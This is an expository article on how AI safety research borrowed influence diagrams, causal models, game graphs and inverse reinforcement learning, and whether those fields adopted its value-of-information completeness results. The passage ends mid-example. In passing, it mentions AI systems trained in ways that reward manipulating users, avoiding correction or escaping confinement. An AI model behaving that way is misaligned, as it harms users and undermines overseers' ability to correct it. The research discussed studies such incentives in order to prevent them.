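# AI Safety Results Adopted in Causal Inference, Game Theory and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

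## The three borrowed formalisms and the test for adoption

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of its theory concerns the incentives of a system trained to maximise an objective, meaning which facts it would benefit from knowing and which parts of the world it would benefit from controlling. Some researchers have built new mathematics for these questions. Others have borrowed influence diagrams and causal models from decision analysis and causal inference, and graphical games from game theory and multi-agent systems. They have also used inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

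Safety research that uses a borrowed framework could in principle also benefit the field it borrows from. A theorem about influence diagrams, for example, holds for everyone who uses them, whatever the reason for proving it. Whether those fields have benefited is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how adoption is defined.

### Influence diagrams and the value of information

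An influence diagram is a directed graph that represents a decision problem. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented it in the mid-1970s. They recalled in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) that it replaced "awkward manipulations of decision trees". A decision tree needs a separate branch for each possible outcome of every event, whereas an influence diagram needs one node per variable.

The nodes come in three kinds. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) uses circles for chance nodes (random variables), squares for decision nodes, and diamonds for utility nodes, whose values the decision maker wants to make large. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the variable at the arrow's tail when choosing.

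Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial, use a garden as their example:

Rain → Sprinkler, Rain → Grass, Sprinkler → Grass

If a fixed probability governs the sprinkler, this is an ordinary probabilistic network. If an agent chooses whether to run it, Sprinkler becomes a decision node, and the arrow from Rain means that the agent can see the weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days, either rain or the sprinkler keeps the grass green, green grass is worth 10, and running the sprinkler reduces utility by 4. A gardener who cannot see the weather does best by always running the sprinkler, which yields a utility of 6 (never running it yields 5 on average). A gardener who can see the weather runs it only on dry days, getting 10 on wet days and 6 on dry ones, an average of 8. The difference, 2, is the value of information of Rain, a concept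 Howard defined in 1966.

In general, write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the best expected utility that any policy attains in model $\mathcal{M}$. An observation $X$ is *material* for decision $D$ if deleting the arrow $X \to D$ lowers that number:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

Classical influence diagrams put all decisions in one fixed order and assume "no forgetting", which means that the decision maker remembers at each decision whatever she knew at earlier ones. A limited-memory influence diagram drops both assumptions. Nilsson and Lauritzen illustrate it with a breeder who raises pigs for four months. Once a month a vet gives a pig an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records, so each treatment decision can depend only on that month's result.

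Forgetting makes the problem much harder, because the best rule for one month may depend on the rules used in the other months. Finding the best strategy in an arbitrary limited-memory diagram generally takes too much computation to be practical. It is feasible in a *soluble* diagram, where some last decision has a rule that is optimal whatever rules the earlier decisions follow. One fixes that rule, treats the decision as a chance node, and moves back to the decision before it. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that every classical influence diagram becomes soluble once one adds all the arrows that "no forgetting" implies.

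### Structural causal models and d-separation

The arrows of an ordinary influence diagram need not stand for causes. To give them that meaning, safety researchers turned to the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An SCM has one equation per variable,

$$V = f^V(\mathrm{Pa}^V, \varepsilon^V),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}^V$ are the variable's direct causes (its parents in the graph) and $\varepsilon^V$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, a recommendation system chooses posts, posts shift the user's opinion, and both affect clicks:

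Posts → Opinion → Clicks, Posts → Clicks

An intervention, written $do(\text{Posts} = d)$, replaces the equation for Posts with the constant $d$ and leaves the other equations alone. A counterfactual also keeps the noise at its actual values and recomputes everything under the changed equation, which gives the opinion this same user would have held after seeing other posts. One can also nest these operations. For example, computing the clicks on the actual posts by a user whose opinion the other posts had formed isolates the part of the posts' effect on clicks that runs through opinion.

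A *causal influence diagram* is an influence diagram whose edges represent causal effects. Its decision node has no equation until the agent picks a policy, which then serves as the equation. Everitt and colleagues credit this combination of two formalisms to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002, so it too had a precedent outside AI safety.

Graphs of this kind are useful because one can read independence off them without knowing any numbers. The rule for doing so is d-separation. Take two variables, a path between them, and a set $Z$ of variables whose values are known. The path is blocked if it contains

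- a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$ with $W$ in $Z$, or
- a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$ with neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ in $Z$.

If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they must be independent given $Z$. Most people are surprised at first that knowing a common effect, or collider, can open a path between its causes. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler, so rain and the sprinkler are independent. Somebody who sees green grass and then hears that it did not rain can conclude that the sprinkler ran.

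Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school:

Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy ← Prediction
High school → Prediction, Gender → Prediction

When the high school and the prediction are known, gender is d-separated from accuracy, so it carries no further information about it. The direct path from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction and is blocked because the prediction is known. A second path is open at the prediction, which is a collider on that path, but is blocked at the high school, which is also known. The high school has an open path to accuracy through education, so it may well be informative.

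D-separation is a *graphical criterion*, a test that uses only the graph. Such a test is sound if whatever it rules out is impossible in every model with that graph, and complete if whatever it does not rule out occurs in at least one such model. In *Causal Networks*, Verma and Pearl (1988) proved that d-separation has both properties relative to a set of axioms about independence. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (1988) proved completeness for probability distributions. So no purely graphical test can find more independences than d-separation does.

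Completeness does not guarantee a dependence in every model with the graph, since two effects can cancel exactly. It also does not automatically transfer to other questions. A variable can be correlated with utility without affecting the best attainable utility, so the value of information needed its own completeness proof.

### Games as trees and as graphs

With several decision makers, "optimal" loses its plain meaning, because each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The standard substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If $\sigma$ lists everyone's strategies and $\sigma_{-a}$ lists those of everyone except player $a$, then $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium when

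$$EU_a(\sigma) \ge EU_a(\sigma_{-a}, \sigma'_a)$$

for every player $a$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma'_a$. The condition constrains only one-player deviations from the strategies actually in place. It therefore admits some odd equilibria, including ones that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

Game theorists usually draw a sequential game as a tree, which they call its extensive form. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf lists the payoffs. When a player cannot tell two nodes apart, the nodes belong to the same information set, and the player must act the same way at both. Trees are general, and small ones are easy to read, but a symmetric tree doubles in size with every added yes-or-no move.

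Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended the influence diagram to this setting. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) labels each decision and utility node with the player who owns it. In their main example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, and a tree belonging to her neighbour Bob blocks it. She may poison the tree. Bob cannot see whether she did, but he can see whether the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor came, and then decides whether to build:

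Poison → Sick → Doctor → Patio, Sick → Dead ← Doctor

The graph shows who has to reason about whom. To decide whether to use the poison, Alice must know how Bob would react to a sick tree. Bob does not need to know Alice's decision rule, because he observes the tree's condition, and her action affects the tree's survival only through that condition. Koller and Milch turned this idea into a graphical criterion for when one decision depends strategically on another, and proved the criterion sound and complete.

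A MAID can be much smaller than the equivalent game tree. Koller and Milch describe $n$ landowners along a new road, each of whom sees only what stands immediately to the north before building. The MAID for this game grows linearly with $n$, while the tree grows exponentially. For a very asymmetric game, however, a naive MAID may be exponentially larger than the tree. Safety researchers later added causal edges to MAIDs and called the result causal games.

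### Inverse reinforcement learning

The last of the borrowed frameworks starts from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities $\tau(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's return over a whole course of events is

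$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward received now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return. $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and found a great many, a difficulty they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every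 policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that prefers a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward function produces behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed optimal choice, under which the demonstrator takes only the best actions:

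$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^\star(s,a').$$

People make mistakes, and a single suboptimal action contradicts that model outright. Researchers therefore often assume Boltzmann-rational choice instead, usually citing Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 recast IRL as Bayesian inference:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^\star(s,a'))}.$$

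Here the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but still sometimes chooses worse ones. The parameter $\beta > 0$, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under any of these models, several reward functions can produce identical behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

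### Who borrowed the tools, and why

Most of the work on causal influence diagrams comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the group in late 2020. The group says on its website that it uses causal models to study what agents have an incentive to do, so that people can build safe and fair AI systems.

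The group worries that a training scheme can reward behaviour nobody intended, such as manipulating users or avoiding correction. Researchers may be able to spot this from a diagram of the training set-up, without any numbers and, as DeepMind (2022) put it in presenting one of the group's papers, before anyone trains the agent. Everitt and colleagues use these influence diagrams to predict what a well-optimised machine will do, whereas decision analysts traditionally drew them to help somebody decide well.

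The researchers deliberately chose an existing formalism. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, lists among the formalism's advantages that causality and influence diagrams were already well-researched topics. This helped in a small way when a commenter on the post, who had a causal-modelling paper about to appear at a conference, pointed the team to earlier work on effects along selected paths. The reply credited "the benefit of speaking the same language". In this exchange safety researchers learned from earlier work in another field, whereas adoption would mean other fields using results from safety research.

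The theorists of reward learning are a looser group that includes Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two reasons to do IRL. The first is to imitate an expert. An engineer training a robot this way doesn't need the inferred reward function to be the expert's real one, as long as the robot performs well. The second is to learn what people actually value, which depends mainly on inferring the real reward function. Skalse and Abate wrote mainly for the second purpose.

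IRL is hard to separate from the safety research that borrows from it. Russell helped pose the IRL problem in 2000 and also co-wrote *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). It would be strange to ask whether IRL researchers have accepted him, but we can still ask whether people who do not share his safety concerns use the paper's theorems.

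### What counts as adoption

Adoption of a result by a field has four steps:

1. Publication: the field's own venues print the result.
2. Background citation: later work in the field mentions it without relying on it.
3. Use: an outside user relies on it in a proof, an algorithm or an experiment.
4. Inclusion: the field's surveys, textbooks or standard software carry it.

An *outside user* is a researcher who shares no authorship with the original paper and whose own work states no AI safety aim.

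The older history of these tools includes examples of ordinary success, such as publication in another field's journal and use in proofs and algorithms. Koller and Milch (2003), both computer scientists, published the journal version of their MAID paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, a game theory journal. Their completeness proof uses the earlier one for d-separation. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled and Hansen, 2013) presents a new exact algorithm for the diagrams that Lauritzen and Nilsson had introduced. None of these researchers needed to share the motives of the people whose results they used.

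The steps do not always come in order. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises five incentive concepts, two of them new in Everitt and colleagues' paper, and refers readers to that paper. This inclusion counts towards adoption, but it does not prove use on its own, because a survey can describe a concept that nobody outside the original circle has yet used.

Shared authors are the most common source of false positives. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies causal games and appeared at a specialist meeting, the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. But Lewis Hammond was also the first author of the paper that introduced causal games, and the 2026 abstract opens with the safety of advanced AI. The paper shows that a specialist venue will publish such work, but not that outside researchers have adopted causal games.

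Safety papers also cite one another. To show that their framework was already useful, Everitt and colleagues list six works that had drawn on it. Everitt is an author of three, and the other three apply the diagrams to safety problems, such as giving an agent no incentive to escape its confinement. These are real applications, but they show adoption in AI safety research, not in causal inference.

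A third trap is mistaking publication at a prestigious general AI conference for adoption. As of April 2025, the working group's publication list included eight papers from AAAI, NeurIPS or ICLR, which cover all of AI or machine learning, and four from narrower conferences: UAI (uncertainty in AI), AAMAS (multi-agent systems) and TARK (rationality and knowledge). It included none from statistics or economics journals. Acceptance at AAAI means that the conference's reviewers thought a paper was good, but few of them will have been statisticians or economists.

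A field may contain several audiences. *Causal Inference* (2025) compares three frameworks for causal questions (potential outcomes, structural models and causal graphs) and leaves out a fourth, Dawid's decision-theoretic approach. A statistician who thinks in potential outcomes might never need a theorem about SCMs, so if such statisticians don't use it, that is only weak evidence that the theorem is bad.

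The same caution applies to software. The working group built and maintains PyCID, a Python library for causal influence diagrams that depends on pgmpy, a general library for probabilistic graphical models. Here the safety researchers are using the field's code. Their methods would count as included in standard software if pgmpy, or a similar library, incorporated them.

Citation counts alone are weak evidence of adoption. Databases index different papers and their totals change from month to month, so a count is meaningful only with its database and date. Even then, passing mentions and self-citations count the same as a proof that would fail without the cited theorem.

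## Completeness proofs for the value of information

By the late 1990s decision analysts had a graphical test for observations that are not worth making. Several had proved versions of it sound, meaning that any observation the test rules out has zero value of information, whatever the probabilities and utilities. But nobody had proved it complete, so when the test did not rule out an observation, an analyst could not tell whether the observation might be valuable or whether a stronger test would have ruled it out.

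Completeness matters for computation as well as theory. An agent making one yes-or-no decision after three yes-or-no observations has 256 deterministic rules to choose from, since each rule gives an answer for each of eight possible situations. With two observations, there are only 16 rules. Discarding a useless observation before solving the diagram therefore saves a lot of computation, and with a complete criterion, analysts would know they had discarded every observation the graph allows them to.

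### The criterion, step by step

Take a decision $D$ and let $U(D)$ be the utility nodes that lie downstream of it. These are the only utilities that the decision can affect. An observation $X$ is *nonrequisite* for $D$ if the other observations, together with $D$ itself, d-separate $X$ from all of them:

$$X \perp U(D) \mid (\mathrm{Pa}(D) \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Otherwise $X$ is requisite. The criterion that Nilsson and Lauritzen proved sound for diagrams with several decisions applies this test repeatedly:

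1. Find an arrow into a decision from a nonrequisite observation.
2. Delete the arrow.
3. Test again on the smaller graph, and stop when every remaining observation is requisite.

The repetition is needed because one deletion can make another possible. Suppose a scout sees the weather and sends a report to a commander on the same side, who can also see the weather and decides whether to march:

Weather → Report → March → Utility
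Weather → March, Weather → Utility

At first, the weather is requisite for the report, because the report can influence the march and the weather affects the march's outcome. But the report is nonrequisite for the march, since the commander already knows the weather. Once we delete the arrow from Report to March, the report no longer affects anything, so the scout gains nothing by checking the weather. We therefore delete the arrow from Weather to Report as well, but keep the one from Weather to March.

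The procedure ends with the same graph, the *minimal reduction*, whatever the order of deletions, but the order affects how long it takes. In a soluble diagram, a single pass is enough if it starts with the last decision and works backwards. A single pass that began with the scout would have kept a useless arrow. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 1999) gave a similar backward procedure for classical influence diagrams. In one of its examples, the decision maker knows five variables when making the last of three decisions, but only one is requisite.

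Soundness is fairly intuitive, because a nonrequisite observation carries no further information about any utility that the decision can still influence, so the decision-maker loses nothing by ignoring it. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that in a soluble diagram each deletion leaves the best attainable utility unchanged, and that any optimal strategy for the minimal reduction is also optimal for the original diagram.

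### Why completeness needs its own proof

The completeness of d-separation guarantees only that utility depends on a requisite observation in some model with the given graph. This does not prove that the observation can have value, because utility can depend on an observation that does not help the agent choose.

The gardener from the previous section shows this. Suppose water became so expensive that running the sprinkler cost 12, when green grass is worth only 10. She would then never run it, whether or not she could see the rain. Rain would still determine whether she ended the day with 10 or with 0, so it would predict her utility perfectly, and yet observing it would be worth nothing. (At the original cost of 4, the same graph gave rain a value of 2. Completeness requires only that some such model exists for each graph.)

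In 1999, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove completeness for classical diagrams with several decisions, but they made this mistake, arguing that an observation is requisite if the distribution of utility depends on it. Everitt and colleagues pointed out the gap two decades later, and also noticed that Nielsen and Jensen had conditioned on the wrong set of variables. Taken literally, the 1999 criterion would classify the high school in the university example as uninformative about grades. The attempt is still evidence that decision analysts had asked the question themselves and, for a time, seemed to have an answer.

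### The proof for a single decision

A completeness proof has to take any graph in which $X$ is requisite and build a model where observing $X$ pays. The simplest case is

X → D → U, X → U

Let $X$ be a fair coin flip and $D$ a decision, each equal to 0 or 1, and let utility be 1 if $D$ matches $X$ and 0 otherwise. An agent who sees $X$ before choosing $D$ copies it and gets 1, while an agent who doesn't see it gets 0.5 on average, whatever she does, so the value of information is 0.5.

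The same idea works in larger graphs, but the construction is slightly more involved. Since $D$ can affect some utility node $U$, there is a directed path from $D$ to $U$, called the *control path*. Since $X$ is requisite, there is also an open path between $X$ and a utility node downstream of $D$, called the *info path*, and we can choose the control path to end at the same node. If the info path contains no collider, it either runs forward from $X$ to $U$ or both ends descend from a common cause. We put a fair coin at the source of the info path and let every other variable on the two paths copy the one before it. The utility node then compares the bit from the control path with the bit from the info path, as in the coin game.

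Colliders make things harder, because a collider transmits nothing when both of its causes vary freely and nobody observes the result. Here is the smallest example:

X → O ← Q → U
X → D, O → D, D → U

Let $X$ and $Q$ be independent fair coins, and let $O$ be their exclusive or, $X \oplus Q$, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The agent sees $X$ and $O$ but not $Q$, and its utility is 1 if its decision $D$ equals $Q$.

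| $X$ | $Q$ | $O = X \oplus Q$ | $X \oplus O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals $Q$, so an agent who sees both $X$ and $O$ can always get utility 1. If she sees only $O$, she learns nothing about $Q$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $O$, and her expected utility falls to 0.5. In effect, $O$ is an encrypted message and $X$ is its key, which is useful only with the message.

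The same trick works for any number of colliders. Put a fair coin at $X$ and at each fork $Q^1, \dots, Q^n$ along the info path, and let each collider be the exclusive or of the two coins beside it. Everything in the middle appears twice and cancels:

$$X \oplus O^1 \oplus O^2 \oplus \dots \oplus O^n = Q^n.$$

For example, with two colliders and coins $X = 1$, $Q^1 = 0$, $Q^2 = 1$, both colliders equal 1, and $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 1 = Q^2$. If the agent observes only a descendant of a collider, the variables between the two pass on the collider's bit.

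The resulting theorem also covers variables that the agent does not currently observe. In a diagram with one decision $D$, a variable $X$ that is not downstream of $D$ has positive value of information in some model with the original graph if and only if $X$ is requisite in the graph with the arrow $X \to D$ added, if it was missing. The theorem does not require the arrows to be causal, so it holds for the ordinary influence diagrams that decision analysts have drawn since the 1970s.

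### Who proved it first

Two groups published this result within a few months of each other. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published their proof at NeurIPS in 2020, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, and Everitt and colleagues published theirs at AAAI in 2021. Lee and Bareinboim worked in a causal inference laboratory at Columbia University and wanted to know which variables an agent should control and which it should observe in order to learn efficiently.

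Lee and Bareinboim's paper has a surprising example in which an agent does worse by setting every variable it can. There are two variables the agent can set and one it can observe. An agent that sets both can never average more than 0.75, even if it uses all the information available. An agent that sets only the first and leaves the second alone gets 1, because the second variable naturally responds to a hidden factor that the agent cannot see. Choosing among such policies requires knowing which observations are redundant, so they arrived at the value-of-information question from a different direction.

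Judging by the dates, the safety researchers were first. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had already stated the single-decision criterion, under the name "observation incentives", in a 2019 preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, credited that preprint with a sound and complete criterion.

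Everitt and colleagues say that the Columbia proof was independent, and say the same of a third proof, by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Bareinboim, also from 2020. Their word is fairly good evidence, because they had little reason to be generous on this point. Lee and Bareinboim did know about the earlier work by the time they published, since they cite both safety preprints in a footnote to the relevant condition and remark that others had recently used it for single decisions. In the footnote, they neither say when they learned of that work nor credit anyone else with a completeness proof. The most natural reading is that the safety researchers were first and the Columbia group found its own proof.

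That footnote counts as a background citation on the four-step scale of adoption. It also suggests that causal inference would have had the single-decision theorem by about 2020 even if no safety researcher had worked on it.

### Why several decisions are harder

Lee and Bareinboim's theorem applies to policies with several decisions, but in that setting it covers only whether dropping an observation can hurt when the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same. Determining the value of information is harder because it means comparing the best policy that uses the observation with the best policy that doesn't, and the two may differ at every decision. An agent that loses one source of information can often make up for it at another decision.

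van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, took on this harder version. They restricted themselves to soluble diagrams, which have a graphical definition. Give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if one can order the decisions so that, for every $i$,

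$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid \mathrm{Pa}(D^i) \cup \{D^i\},$$

where $\Pi^{<i}$ are the rules for the decisions earlier in the order. In other words, once the agent has her current observations and has made her choice, learning which rules she followed earlier would tell her nothing more about the utilities still at stake. The pig breeder's diagram fails this test. Classical influence diagrams pass it, and so do some diagrams with forgetting.

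To see why the single-decision proof breaks down, consider this graph, which is soluble:

X → D → V → X′ → D′ → U
V → D′, X → D′, X → U, Q′ → X′, Q′ → U

We want a model in which observing $X$ is valuable for the first decision, $D$, when the control path from $D$ to $U$ runs through a second decision, $D'$. The obvious construction fails because the agent also observes $X$ at $D'$. In this construction, $X$ is a fair coin, $V$ and $X'$ copy $D$, and the utility is 1 if $D'$ equals $X$. The agent can earn 1 by copying the coin at $D$ and passing it along, but she can also earn 1 by ignoring the coin at $D$ and reading it directly at $D'$, so observing $X$ at $D$ has no value.

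The model fails because nothing makes the agent pass on the message at $D'$. Van Merwijk and colleagues supply a reason by using the spare variable $Q'$:

- $Q'$ consists of two random bits, numbered 0 and 1.
- The choice at $D$ determines $V$, which is the number of one of these bits. $X'$ reveals the value of that bit and nothing about the other one.
- At $D'$ the agent, who sees $V$, $X'$ and the coin, names a bit of $Q'$ and states its value. She earns 1 if the value is right and another 1 if the number she named equals the coin $X$.

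At $D'$, she can be sure only of the bit selected at $D$. To earn 2 every time, she must therefore select bit number $X$ at $D$, which requires seeing the coin there. If she can't see it, she selects the wrong bit half the time. When that happens, her best response is to name the right number and guess the bit's value, which earns 1.5 on average. Overall she averages 1.75 instead of 2, so the value of information is 0.25.

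### Trees of systems and homomorphisms

Van Merwijk and colleagues define a *system* as a control path, an info path and the paths from colliders to the decision. In the example, $D$ needed one system and $D'$ needed another to give the agent a reason to cooperate. In a larger graph, the paths of the second system may run through a third decision, which needs its own system, and so on. The result is a *tree of systems*, whose root is the system for the arrow $X \to D$ in question. Whenever a path in one system includes an arrow from an observation into another decision, the system for that arrow is a child of the first.

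From this we know which reasons to supply, but the systems may overlap. One variable might have to carry a coin flip for the first system while hiding a bit for the second, and the agent might use information from one system to do well in the other. The proof would be much easier if every variable had only one role.

The solution is to prove the theorem on a larger, tidier graph and then bring the answer back. If a variable has two jobs, split it into two copies. An *influence diagram homomorphism* is a map from the nodes of the new graph to the nodes of the old one that makes this legitimate. It must satisfy four conditions:

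- Chance nodes map to chance nodes, decisions to decisions and utilities to utilities.
- Each arrow in the new graph either maps to an arrow in the old graph or connects two copies of the same node.
- If a decision observed a variable in the old graph, every copy of the decision observes every copy of the variable.
- If the new graph has two copies of the same decision, one of them observes the other.

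The last two conditions ensure that splitting neither hides information from the agent nor gives her any extra, so policies on the new graph correspond exactly to policies on the old one. To convert a model on the new graph into one on the old graph, one combines the copies of each node. If a variable had two copies with one bit each, the original carries both bits, and if a utility node had two copies, the original's value is their sum. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that a homomorphism preserves solubility, and that if an observation has positive value in the new model, so does the corresponding observation in the old one.

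The proof starts with a graph in which $X \to D$ survives the reduction and builds a tree of systems for that arrow. It then copies variables until each has a single position in the tree, adjusts any info path that starts with an arrow into its observation, and deletes the arrows that no system uses, except arrows into decisions, which must stay. In the resulting *normal form*, the agent gains nothing at one decision from information that belongs to systems nearer the root. The argument then works backwards from the last decision, where she must reproduce what she has just observed to get the maximum utility. Given that she does so there, she must do the same at the decision before it, and so on back to $D$, where she must copy $X$ and can't do so without observing it.

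Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a soluble graph with an arrow from a chance node $X$ to a decision $D$. The theorem is that $X$ has strictly positive value of information for $D$ in some model with graph $\mathcal{G}$ if and only if the minimal reduction of $\mathcal{G}$ still contains $X \to D$.

So for chance observations in soluble diagrams, no purely graphical criterion can improve on the one Nilsson and Lauritzen published in 2000. The theorem can also be applied to a variable the agent does not yet observe by first adding an arrow from that variable to the decision, provided the diagram stays soluble.

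The paper's example comes from AI safety. A machine acts several times, each time after a human suggests an action, and its rewards depend on something the human knows and the machine does not. Van Merwijk and colleagues found that every arrow from a suggestion to the machine's action survives the reduction. This makes precise an earlier claim by Smitha Milli and colleagues that such a machine can learn about its reward from the orders it receives. The graph allows for the machine to benefit from listening but does not guarantee that it always will. The team also added the multi-decision test to its library PyCID, which had previously handled only one decision. Researchers in causal inference have since used the theorem, as the next section describes.

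### Remembering what one decided

The theorem applies to observations of chance variables and not to an agent's memory of her own past decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues give a small counterexample:

D → D′ → U, D → U

Here the agent makes a first choice, remembers it, makes a second choice, and receives a utility that depends on both. The reduction keeps the arrow from $D$ to $D'$ because $D$ affects $U$ directly. Remembering the first choice seems like it could matter. For example, if utility is 1 when the two choices match, the agent would surely want to know her first choice.

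But she can plan to choose 0 both times. She sees nothing before the first choice, so an optimal policy can fix that choice in advance, and if she knows her plan, she does not need to remember carrying it out. This argument holds for any numbers on the graph, so the memory has no value in any model. The criterion does not show this, so although it is sound, it is incomplete for past decisions.

Lee and Bareinboim handled this case using the fact that some optimal policy is always deterministic. Under a deterministic policy, everything the agent saw before a decision determines that decision. They therefore add such *implied* decisions to the set of known variables before testing for d-separation. In the counterexample, the agent saw nothing before $D$, so $D$ counts as known from the start, and the test correctly identifies the memory as redundant.

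Memories of decisions are not always worthless, however. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin before the first choice and forgets it before the second, when she can remember only what she chose. She earns 1 if the second choice matches the coin:

Coin → D → D′ → U, Coin → U

She can now use her first choice to record the coin. If she copies the coin at $D$ and copies $D$ at $D'$, she earns 1 every time. Without the memory she would earn 0.5.

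This last graph is also insoluble, because the best rule for the second decision depends on the rule used at the first. If her first rule is to copy the coin, she should copy her note at the second decision. If her first rule is to write down the opposite, she should reverse the note.

### Insoluble diagrams

In an insoluble diagram the agent may have to coordinate with herself, or with teammates, across decisions made with different information. The ordinary criterion still deletes some useless observations there, but it can miss others. Imagine two partners who each see the same coin toss and then choose heads or tails without communicating, winning 1 if they agree:

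Coin → D₁ → U ← D₂ ← Coin

Each partner's observation of the coin passes the usual test because the coin helps to predict what the other will do, but the observation is worthless. Their expected winnings are an average over the two ways the coin can land, so one of these must be at least as good for them as the average. They can do as well without seeing the coin by agreeing beforehand to act as though it had landed that way.

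Lee and Bareinboim's second theorem generalises this argument. It gives conditions under which a set of observations can go without reducing the best attainable reward. One chooses some decisions, the observations to delete from them and the observations to keep, and puts all of these variables in an order. Roughly, the conditions are that

- **I.** given the chosen decisions and the kept observations, the outcome is independent of the rules the agent follows at those decisions;
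- **II.** given the decisions and kept observations that come before it in the order, each kept observation is independent of the earlier rules, the earlier deleted observations and any hidden causes that one has included;
- **III.** in the order, every decision comes after the variables it depends on and before the variables it affects.

All the independence tests treat implied decisions as known. When the three conditions hold, one can rewrite the expected reward to separate the deleted observations from the outcome. A further check then shows whether the agent can act as if each deleted observation had its best value, as the two partners did with the coin.

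This criterion is sound, and it is stronger than the one for soluble diagrams. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) partly answered whether it is also complete. Robin Evans, a statistician at Oxford, supervised Ryan Carey's doctorate, and Carey's thesis includes the work. Lee is the same Sanghack Lee mentioned earlier. The two lines of research had met in a footnote in 2020 and had now become a collaboration, and Carey thanks Lee as a collaborator in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). Lee's involvement is a sign of real interest from a causal inference researcher, although a co-author does not count as an outside user.

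They proved that condition I is necessary in the following sense. Suppose that every decision in a graph can affect the outcome, that every observation passes the single-decision test, and that condition I fails for every observation. Then each observation is material in some model with that graph. The note-to-self example is one such case, and no general criterion had settled it before this paper. The theorem's assumption covers the whole graph, not just the observation of interest, because the proof has to make other decisions matter in order to make one observation matter, as we saw with two decisions.

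Their construction also had to be more careful than the exclusive or. Consider a graph where an earlier decision $D$ sees both $X$ and $O$, and a later decision $D'$ sees $X$ and $D$ but not $O$:

X → O ← Q → U
X → D ← O, D → D′ ← X, D′ → U

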